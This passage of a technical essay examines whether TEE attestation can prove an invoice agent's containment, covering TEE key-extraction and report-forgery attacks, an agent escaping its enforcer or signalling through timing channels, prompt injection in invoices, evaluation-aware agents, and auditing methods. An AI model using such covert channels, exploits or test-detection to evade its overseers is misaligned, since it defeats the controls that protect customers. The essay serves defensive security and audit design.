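| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan, its first generation | None | Control of the host's software and firmware | The attacker can forge reports for any firmware version |

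The TEE.fail attack would fit into a routine maintenance visit once the equipment is ready. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites a figure of three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes.

#### What a forged report looks like

The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key lets anyone pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code unprotected. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts that TEE.fail's researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. An attacker would replace those measurements with the reference value. The nonce would be fresh and the firmware would look current, so all the invoice firm's tests would pass. The firm would then encrypt its invoices with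 the attacker's public key.

This undermines C1 to C5 as well as C6. If the report is forged, the firm has no evidence that an enforcer is running at all.

Asking for evidence from the GPU may not help. Chuang and colleagues ran AI workloads with no TEE protection and still passed the check by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer's GPU as their own.

The AMD result was narrower. TEE.fail obtained keys belonging to a program in a confidential VM, not the key that signs AMD's reports. An attacker who did this to the enforcer's VM might still obtain the accounting password or the key to the agent ledger.

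Shen and Qin obtained the root secret behind AMD's attestation reports on EPYC Milan. The chip derives each firmware version's signing key by hashing that secret a set number of times. Newer versions use fewer hashes, and nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who breaks old firmware shouldn't be able to sign as new firmware. But someone with the root secret can compute every key. A Milan report that shows the latest firmware is therefore no evidence that the chip is running it. Requiring a minimum version doesn't fix this, so the customer has to refuse that generation of processor.

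Shen and Qin's attacker also needs only full control of the host and the ability to change its firmware, which an operator already has. Confidential computing is supposed to withstand this attacker. Shen and Qin reported the two halves of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026, and have published the code. They tested only Milan, so their results give no direct evidence about later generations.

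### The chip makers' reply, and when it falls short

AMD and Intel both treat physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation for TEE.fail, and Intel doesn't plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. A firm that relies only on CVE lists could easily miss such attacks.

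Intel's fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors have a mode that checks memory integrity, which gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel doesn't claim that this mode stops an attacker who only reads the encrypted memory, and TEE.fail works on both generations.

Better encryption would need new chips. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers had stronger memory protection, but Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped it from the server version to expand protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

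The makers' reply is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears other tenants or remote hackers, because a locked data centre keeps those attackers away from the memory slots. It is weaker for a customer who fears a dishonest insider. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as routes of attack, and says the attack leaves no trace.

The reply is insufficient when the operator is the adversary, because the operator decides who may open the server and also controls the kernel, so it meets both of TEE.fail's conditions. Chuang and colleagues point out that the makers of real products rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use TEEs precisely so that nobody has to trust the operator. The invoice firm uses a TEE for the same reason.

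Chuang and colleagues can use a stolen Intel key to sign false reports on any processor. A dishonest operator could therefore steal the key from one spare machine and use it to sign false reports for the others, without attacking the server that runs the agent.

How much this matters depends on the operator. A large cloud company would risk a great deal by reading one firm's invoices. A small provider that runs its own servers has fewer people who might notice, and it may have a stronger motive. A government could compel either kind of operator to give it access.

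### Countermeasures

#### Attested ownership and location

The manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, so the verifier can check whether that chip belongs to an organisation it trusts.

*TEE Anchor* does this with ordinary digital certificates. The organisation reads the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the identifier in the manufacturer's evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. A report signed with a key from another machine fails the comparison. The extra check takes about five milliseconds on Intel's platforms. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm, though the Arm tests had to use an emulator.

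The alternatives that *TEE Anchor* discusses are less general. AMD can issue a cloud provider a special signing key that shows where a report came from, but this works only for AMD machines and, it seems, only for cloud companies. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work much like *TEE Anchor*, but only on Intel hardware. Data Center Execution Assurance uses a separate security chip, or a virtual version of one, which takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds another component that an attacker could break.

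*TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. Its scheme stops an outsider from passing off a machine kept elsewhere as part of a well-run data centre, but it doesn't stop the data centre's owner from attacking a machine that the owner has certified. If the operator is the adversary, someone else has to sign the certificates, such as a company that inspects the building and keeps the only keys to the cages. No system described here uses that arrangement.

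#### Controlled premises

The firm could also put the machine in its own building, or in one that the operator's staff can enter only with an escort. This defends more directly against interposers, but not against an attack like the one on Milan, which an operator can carry out remotely. The firm then has to guard, power and repair the machine, which may cost more than the invoices justify.

#### Revocation

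A manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, but only after someone discovers and reports the leak. *TEE Anchor* lets the organisation withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Neither kind of revocation helps with an attack that nobody has noticed, and an attacker with a working key has a strong incentive to hide the attack.

#### Two makers' hardware together

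If the firm requires evidence from two makers' hardware, as Apple does for its servers in Google's data centres, a forger needs both makers' keys. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system called CrossGuard that lets Intel and AMD environments verify each other. Using two makers' hardware is a good defence against a flaw like the one in Milan, which affects only one maker's hardware.

Using a second maker's hardware is less effective against an operator who has both machines in the same room, since interposers work on both makers' memory. It can also weaken C6, because if both machines hold the invoices in readable form, an attacker needs to break into only one. The firm should therefore use the second maker's hardware to confirm the set-up, and keep the invoices off it.

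### A measured enforcer with an unknown bug

Suppose the signing key is safe and the firm's verifier accepts the report at nine o'clock. At eleven, the agent sends the enforcer a malformed file request and takes over the enforcer's VM through a bug that no reviewer spotted. At noon, the firm asks for a new report, and the compromised VM requests one from the hardware as usual. The measurement is the same as before because it describes the software loaded at launch, so the report is accurate and passes.

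Abdollahi and colleagues state that attestation doesn't prove that measured software remains uncompromised. Requesting reports more often won't solve this problem. The firm would do better to compare the enforcer's record with one the agent can't reach, such as the accounting service's list of logins. If the service lists 40 logins and the enforcer's record accounts for only 37, something is wrong even if the attestation report is valid.

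Restarting the enforcer every night from the approved image would remove an intruder who was only in its memory. The restart should also use a clean disk, because an intruder could have altered files on the old one.

Abdollahi and colleagues note that Arm's hardware doesn't by itself protect stored data from rollback, in which someone replaces current data with an older copy. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the older copy still decrypts. A hostile host could restore last month's disk, and with it a policy that the firm has since tightened. The same team has prototyped a link to ShieldFS, a file system that detects such replacements. NVIDIA also leaves secure storage to the application. The firm can protect itself by having the enforcer check the policy's version against an outside record, such as the agent ledger, before it uses the policy.

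### A faithful report about a bad policy

A measurement can't reveal a mistake in the policy, because the firm computes the reference value from the same mistaken file. Suppose the firm means to allow one accounting service but writes a rule that permits every address under the supplier's domain. That domain also hosts a public page where anyone can upload files. The enforcer applies the rule as written, so the agent can publish the invoices there.

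In AISI's tests, the sandbox did what its settings allowed. Attestation protects a policy from alteration, even if the policy is bad.

The firm can catch many such mistakes before launch with a list of requests that must fail, such as uploading to the public page or reading the payroll folder. Someone other than the policy's author should write the list, since the author will probably overlook the same things twice. The firm should test every new version against the list.

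Changes to an agent's privileges while it is working need their own rule. Abdollahi and colleagues describe Progent, a research system whose current design can narrow an agent's privileges automatically but needs approval to widen them. That seems a sensible default, because a narrower policy may stop the job but won't expose the invoices.

### Hidden signals

An agent can send information without opening a connection, even if every file request it makes complies with the policy. It might pause briefly before a request to signal a 0 and longer to signal a 1, and the host could read the message by timing the pauses.

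Airlock reduces such channels but doesn't remove them. Abdollahi and colleagues note that the agent's VM could encode data in the timing of its requests to the host's virtual devices or in the values it sends them. It could also signal by slowing down parts of the processor that it shares with other programs. On current Arm designs, the host can see that one VM has a notification waiting for the other, though not the data that goes with it. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the next version of Arm's interrupt controller to hide the notification too.

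The faster such a channel is, the more serious it is. At one bit a second, leaking a 20-digit account number would take a little over a minute, and leaking a two-megabyte scan of an invoice would take about 185 days. A slow channel is therefore a much greater risk to passwords and keys than to archives, which is another reason to keep the accounting password out of the agent's VM.

A signal also needs a receiver, and nobody is timing the pauses if the host is honest and no other hostile program shares the processor. The firm can get much of this protection by renting a whole machine, so that no other customer's programs run on it. That doesn't help if the operator is timing the pauses, because the operator still runs the host.

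The receiver could also be a permitted service, since the accounting service can detect when each request arrives. The enforcer could obscure this timing by sending requests at fixed intervals, say every ten seconds, though this would slow the agent. Attestation could then confirm that the measured enforcer follows this schedule, but not whether any agent had tried to signal.

### Harm through a permitted exit

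Harm through a permitted service is probably the most likely failure for the invoice firm, because the agent can send false information to the accounting service without bypassing any controls. The attestation report would still be valid and the record complete.

Some systems check the content an agent sends as well as its destination. Abdollahi and colleagues mention two, CaMeL and Fides, that control how information flows through an agent. CaMeL separates the trusted plan for a task from the untrusted results that tools return, and Fides labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. Such a system could let the agent send invoice totals to the accounting service but block it from putting a supplier's bank details in an email, even if both go to the same address.

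These systems depend on a trusted component to track labeled data. An agent that had taken over its own VM could remove the labels inside it, so under the firm's assumptions the enforcer would have to do the tracking. But the enforcer has access only to what goes in and out of the VM. If the agent reads an invoice and later writes a sentence about it, the enforcer can't reliably determine where each fact came from. It could treat everything the agent writes after reading an invoice as confidential, which is safe but might block much of the agent's useful work.

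Ordinary office controls may do more for less money. The firm can give the agent read-only access to the entries and have a clerk enter the matches. The clerk can also check a random sample of the agent's work against the paper invoices. If the agent has falsified 20 invoices and the clerk checks 5% of the total, the chance of finding at least one is about 64%. If the agent has falsified only one, the chance is 5%, so the clerk should check every large payment and sample only the small ones.

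### Why attestation can't show what an agent intends

A measurement is a hash of files, so it can show "code integrity, not intent integrity", as Otsuka and colleagues put it. The hash changes if someone edits the agent's code or swaps its model, but the agent's aims can change while every file stays the same.

An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice still passes attestation. The hardware correctly confirms that the agent is running the approved software, which follows instructions in text.

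An agent could also have had the wrong aim from the start. A hash of its weights identifies the model, but nobody can predict the model's behavior from the hash. Attestation can still help indirectly by showing that the firm is getting the model an auditor tested, though this assurance is only as good as the tests.

Otsuka and colleagues examine two methods that come closer to verifying an agent's intent. Agent Behavioral Contracts attach formal rules to an agent's identity and check its actions against them as it runs, but an agent that obeys every rule while pursuing a different goal would pass the checks. SVIP uses a model's internal states to show that a particular model produced an output, but it can't show whether an attacker manipulated the model's reasoning. Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether cryptography can ever prove intent.

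C1 to C6 limit what the agent can reach, so they do not depend on whether it is aligned. A provider that offers attestation as evidence that its agent is "aligned" or "trustworthy" is making a claim that no measurement can support.

### Verdicts on the six claims

These verdicts assume an Airlock-style design, a passing report, a reviewed build and a model that the provider hosts on ordinary machines.

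| Claim | Verdict | Assumption or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Only an approved build runs | Proved under an assumption for the two VMs; not proved for the hosted model | Nobody has extracted the signing key |
| C2. Two endpoints and no others | Proved under an assumption | The enforcer has no flaw that the agent can exploit |
| C3. One folder to read, one to write | Proved under an assumption | The enforcer handles every path and account correctly |
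| C4. The password never enters the agent's machine | Proved under an assumption | The accounting service never sends it back |
| C5. A record before every outgoing connection | Proved under an assumption for HTTPS; not proved for lookups and unencrypted requests, which don't wait | Nobody has compromised the enforcer, and the outside ledger is honest |
| C6. The operator can't read the invoices | Not proved | The hosted model receives the text, and the operator has physical access |

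Proving any of the six requires an assumption. C2 to C5 also depend on the assumption behind C1, because a forged report could describe an enforcer that isn't there. C4 and C5 require the enforcer to be correct as well.

The firm could improve the verdict on C6 by running an open-weight model inside the sealed environment and keeping the machine where the operator can't open it unobserved. C6 would then assume that the chip and its firmware have no flaw the operator can exploit remotely, that the guards do their job, and that the agent isn't signalling to the host.

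## Having an auditor of the customer's choice check it

The verdicts on C1 to C6 assume that somebody has rebuilt the software, reviewed the enforcer and read the records. The invoice firm employs accountants, not kernel engineers, so it will probably hire an auditor. The provider has to cooperate at almost every step, and each refusal limits what the auditor can honestly conclude:

| Step | What the provider hands over | What a refusal means for the opinion |
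|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the containment claim | A list of every exit, every component the claim depends on, and everyone who can change the policy | There is nothing to test, so the auditor should decline the job |
| 2. Settle access and confidentiality | A signed agreement on what the auditor may see, keep and publish | The auditor can advise the firm privately, but outsiders shouldn't rely on the result |
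| 3. Run a verifier the provider doesn't control | Signed attestation reports that contain the auditor's own nonces | No opinion on any claim, because nothing shows which software ran |
| 4. Rebuild and review the enforcer | Source code, build recipe and policy files | The opinion can say only that the build hasn't changed |
| 5. Try forbidden actions from inside | A test copy of the same build, with full control of the agent's virtual machine | The opinion on C2 to C5 rests on reading code, and has to say so |
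| 6. Read a sample of the run-time records | A complete list of sessions, and the full record of each one the auditor picks | No opinion on how the agent behaved in use |
| 7. Report | Corrections of fact, and a reason for each redaction it wants | The auditor reports which parts the provider blocked |
| 8. Repeat after each update | Notice of the new build, with its source, before it goes live | The opinion lapses on the day of the update |

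A provider may refuse because it licensed part of the enforcer from a supplier who forbids disclosure, not necessarily to hide something. Either way, the auditor can't test the missing part, so the effect on the opinion is the same.

### The claim and the terms

In a pilot review of Anthropic's argument about sabotage risks, METR (2025) asked the company to confirm, in a checklist, the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on. The invoice firm's auditor could do the same, with questions such as whether anyone can change the policy without a restart, and whether the agent's virtual machine has more than one network interface. A named engineer at the provider should sign the answers. METR couldn't publish the answers it received, so it helps to agree on whether answers can be published before asking for them.

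Publication terms vary a good deal. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which is the minimum readers need. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend better terms in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The evaluator should get whatever it asks for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which the company must share. The company may redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluator should tell readers whether the redactions matter to its conclusions.

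Those terms suit a public report. The invoice firm should add a term that lets its auditor tell it everything relevant to C1 to C6, including anything the public version omits.

### Checking reports and attacking the enforcer

The auditor runs the verifier on a machine outside the provider's network, chooses each nonce and keeps every signed report. A program can check every session, because checking a report only requires testing whether the signature is valid and whether the measurement equals the reference value, which takes no judgement. Jin and colleagues measured five milliseconds per report, and at that rate 10,000 sessions would take less than a minute.

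The auditor should also compare the number of reports with the provider's bill. If the provider charged for 10,000 sessions and the verifier has 9,940 reports, there is no evidence of what was running in the other 60 sessions.

After rebuilding the software and reviewing the enforcer's code, the auditor attacks the enforcer from inside the agent's virtual machine. This requires control of that machine's kernel, since the claims assume that a hostile agent may have it. The auditor should use scripts for most of the tests, because an agent might simply decline to attack, and its good manners would look like containment. The scripts could try to:

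- contact an unlisted address, by name and by number
- hide data in a DNS lookup
- reach a file outside the permitted folder through a symbolic link
- relabel a file request as coming from a more privileged account
- find a dummy password, which the auditor has given to the enforcer, in the agent's memory
- send data through any network interface that the policy doesn't mention.

Some permitted requests must also succeed, because otherwise a machine with no network connection would pass. The auditor should count the permitted connections and check that the record lists every one, which tests C5 directly.

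The test copy must have the same measurement as the machines in daily use. Otherwise the provider could give the auditor a stricter enforcer than the one it runs for customers. Someone could still write an enforcer that is stricter when it detects a test, but the code for this would be in the source, and the reviewer should find it.

### Sampling the records

A program can search all the records for unlisted addresses and forbidden paths, but it's harder to automate a judgment such as whether the agent needed to open 400 old invoices to match one new one. Someone who knows the job has to read the record and decide. At 20 minutes a session, reading 10,000 sessions would take more than 3,000 hours, so the auditor reads a sample.

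Suppose the agent ran 10,000 sessions last quarter, and the auditor reads 300 chosen at random and finds no violation. If a share p of all sessions contains a violation, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)^300 = 0.05
>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If the auditor finds no violations, the bound is roughly three divided by the sample size, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. A bound of 0.1% would therefore require reading 3,000 sessions. If the 300 sessions contain one violation, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

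A bound of 1% still allows nearly 100 bad sessions in the quarter. If only one session was bad, such as one in which the agent approved a large fraudulent invoice, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. As with the clerk's spot checks, the auditor should therefore read every session that led to a large payment and sample the rest.

The calculation also assumes readers recognise every violation. If they notice only four in five, the bound is 1.25%. The firm and the auditor should agree on what counts as a violation before anyone opens a record, because it's tempting to explain away an odd record afterwards.

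Updates leave fewer sampled sessions for each build. If the provider shipped four builds during the quarter and the 300 sessions split evenly among them, each build has only 75, and the bound for each is about 4%.

#### When someone can tell which sessions are in the sample

The arithmetic works only if the examined sessions resemble the others. Suppose the provider knows in advance which 300 the auditor will read and makes sure they're clean, while 5% of the other 9,700 contain violations. The auditor reports a bound of 1%, but the true rate is 4.85%. Reading more sessions doesn't help if the provider also knows in advance which ones they will be.

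The agent can cause the same problem on its own. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A session with made-up suppliers and unusually neat invoices could look like a test to the agent.

The auditor should therefore choose from real sessions that have already ended, and draw the random numbers only after the outside ledger has fixed the records. By then neither the agent nor the provider can change what happened. Unless the firm has its own copies, the provider could still claim to have lost an embarrassing record, so any missing record should count as a violation.

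An auditor may want AI models to read the sessions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research tried this on the Hugging Face incident because there was too much material for people to read, and acknowledged that the AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A sensible compromise is for people to read the 300 random sessions and a model to search the other 9,700 for anything a person should look at. The sessions it flags should not be added to the random sample.

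### Wording the opinion

Here is a sound opinion for the invoice firm. The figures are invented:

> The firm appointed and paid us. This opinion covers the two virtual machines whose measurements appear in the annex, from 1 July to 30 September 2026. It assumes a hostile agent and a hostile operator, but no physical attack on the hardware. We rebuilt the software from source and obtained the same measurements. Our own verifier accepted a fresh attestation report for each of the 10,000 sessions. We made 240 forbidden requests from inside a test copy, and the enforcer refused them all. We read the records of 300 sessions, chosen at random after the quarter ended, and found no action that the job didn't need. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of sessions contained such an action, provided that our reviewers can recognise one. In our opinion, C1 held for the two virtual machines, C2 to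 C4 held, and C5 held for HTTPS connections. This assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key, that the accounting service never returned the password, that whoever runs the outside ledger is honest, and that the enforcer has no exploitable flaw that we missed. We give no opinion on C6 or on the hosted model, because the provider didn't let us examine the model service. We didn't check whether the agent's matches are correct. The opinion lapses when either measurement changes.

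An overstated opinion on the same work might read:

> We independently verified that the agent runs in a secure, fully contained environment. Customer data stays private at all times, and we found no evidence of unauthorised activity.

This opinion doesn't identify a build or a date, so the provider could leave it on its website after updating the software. It says that the data is private, although the invoice text goes to a model service that nobody examined. An auditor who had read no records could truthfully say that they had "found no evidence". The provider's marketing staff will be tempted to shorten the sound opinion into something like this, so the engagement terms should forbid quoting the sound opinion without its limits.

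METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are useful models. When it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risks, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text, assessed the redactions against four criteria, and tried to mark where its conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence. In a separate review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It also committed to publishing another update if changes to Anthropic's final text affected its opinions. For a sealed environment, a new measurement would trigger an updated review.

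### Two published reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta commissioned two outside reviews of Private Processing, a service that runs its AI models in TEEs so they can, for example, summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the user's device checks the servers' measurements against a third party's ledger when it connects. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) identifies the third party as Cloudflare, whose ledger records approved software images and hashes of the model's prompts.

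NCC Group's specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI worked remotely for 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. They reported 21 findings. The most relevant to containment is that the confidential VM set up network interfaces it didn't need. NCC Group (2025) warned that the hypervisor could have assigned these interfaces and that private data could have left through them. For the invoice firm, an interface like this would let data leave without passing through the enforcer.

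Trail of Bits, an American security company, spent 12 weeks on its review. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. One of the eight was a basic mistake in attestation. The server's attestation report contained no timestamp or random number from the user's device. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who had broken into a TEE once could therefore have saved its report and keys and replayed them indefinitely. The device would have accepted these replays even though it checked every session.

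Trail of Bits also describes how Meta fixed a problem with firmware versions by checking them against AMD's certificate and requiring a minimum version in the app. Shen and Qin's attack would bypass this fix on AMD's Milan chips. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* reports that Meta addressed all 28 issues before release. "Addressed" can mean less than "fixed", so a careful customer would look up each finding in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, which Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) wrote for Meta.

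These reviews are good evidence that outside auditors find serious flaws in attested services, even when a large company has built the service carefully and is paying for the audit. They also show how quickly an audit can go out of date. Both reports date from August 2025, and Trail of Bits' findings became public only in April 2026. Meta has revised the system's technical white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), twice since those reports, in March and October 2026. The revisions don't prove that the software changed in ways that matter, but a customer who relies on the 2025 reviews should check whether it did.

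Neither review let the public check everything. NCC Group said that fully verifiable transparency would require Meta to open-source all files and binaries and cover them with attestation. It also described the track records of the AMD and NVIDIA hardware as imperfect.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Meta chose the auditors of its own service, and the large AI laboratories also choose theirs. Their recent agreements are for embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues date the first such assessment to March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

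#### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September 2026. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
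| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; later, its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI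 can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, though its account of the terms draws largely on the published announcements.)

The missing messages probably matter most. A team at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and an assessor is more likely to find evidence of that in a chat channel than in a document prepared for the assessment.

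OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that, under the terms, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, which seems a fair judgement. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose role looks to him like contract work.

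#### Anthropic, METR and Faculty

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Newer evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

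Financial independence is harder to establish for Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). *Jakie warunki musi spełnić niezależna kontrola AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, questions whether an inspector can act against a company that pays it and also works with its owner. The doubt is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among the things an evaluator needs.

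Pressure on an evaluator can be quite mild. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback changed nothing important to their conclusions. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they also said their drafting and redacting were influenced by the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. A better contract wouldn't remove that worry, because evaluators would still need companies to invite them.

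For the invoice firm, what these agreements cover matters as much as the assessors' independence. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so an assessor could do that work perfectly without learning anything about the sandbox that handles the firm's invoices.

### When the customer appoints the auditor

An auditor whom the firm appoints depends on the firm rather than the provider for its next job, which creates a different bias. A manager who has already bought the agent may want a clean report to show the board, and a firm that wants to leave its contract early may want a bad one. The auditor may also sell other services to the provider. The auditor should disclose both relationships in its report, and the firm shouldn't make any part of the fee depend on the result.

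Cost is a bigger obstacle for most customers. Assuming a rate of $2,000 a day, NCC Group's 115 person-days would cost $230,000, probably more than the agent saves the firm in a year. But much of that work would be the same for every customer on the same build. Fifty customers sharing the bill would pay $4,600 each, and each would then need an auditor only for its own policy, attestation checks and sample of records. The customers would have to agree on whom to hire. The provider could object to a candidate with a clear conflict of interest, but it shouldn't draw up the shortlist.

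Sharing auditors also helps the provider, which can't host a separate team for each of a thousand customers. Attestation further reduces the number of auditors who need to visit, because any number of them can send nonces and check reports remotely, and a customer that keeps its own records can give them to anyone it likes. The provider needs to admit auditors only for the source review and the tests from inside.

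The provider still has reason to worry about those visitors, because a customer could be a competitor or could hire one. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators on site, limiting what they take away, vetting them, and requiring a cooling-off period before they work elsewhere. According to Reuters, the laboratories have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Few people can review a policy enforcer, so that rule could leave some customers without a qualified auditor. For the most sensitive material, both sides could run the audit inside a TEE, as Schnabl and colleagues propose.

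### What the law requires

Illinois' SB 315 comes closest to a legal duty to audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer (a company that builds the most advanced models) must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's requirements. One requirement is to publish a framework describing how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer picks the auditor, and the audit covers the developer's duties under the statute, not a promise to a customer. The provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote mention neither hardware attestation nor any right for customers. A company that builds an invoice agent on someone else's model may well fall outside these provisions.

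California's AB 1405 deals with a registry of AI auditors. A registry could help the firm find and compare auditors, but being listed doesn't give an auditor access to a provider's systems.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary, and customers aren't party to it. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but according to Reuters, the one-page text doesn't specify how companies should conduct the reviews, so it sets no rule on attestation. By signing a public letter from evaluators, more than 200 researchers have asked for firmer conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, but those conditions aren't binding either.

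The invoice firm therefore shouldn't count on any of the three for attestation or for a right to audit, and it should write both into its contract. A clause might read:

> The provider will supply an attestation report for every session, in response to a nonce that the firm or its auditor chooses. The firm may appoint an auditor to check C1 to C6 before the service starts, after each change to the measured software or the policy, and after any incident. The provider may reject an auditor only for a stated conflict of interest or a failed security check. It will grant each request for access or explain its refusal in writing within five working days. If a refusal prevents the auditor from reaching an opinion, the firm may end the contract without penalty.

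A large bank could probably get this clause, but a small firm may have to accept the provider's standard terms. The small firm could instead negotiate together with other customers, or choose a provider that publishes its enforcer's source code and lets anyone request an attestation report.
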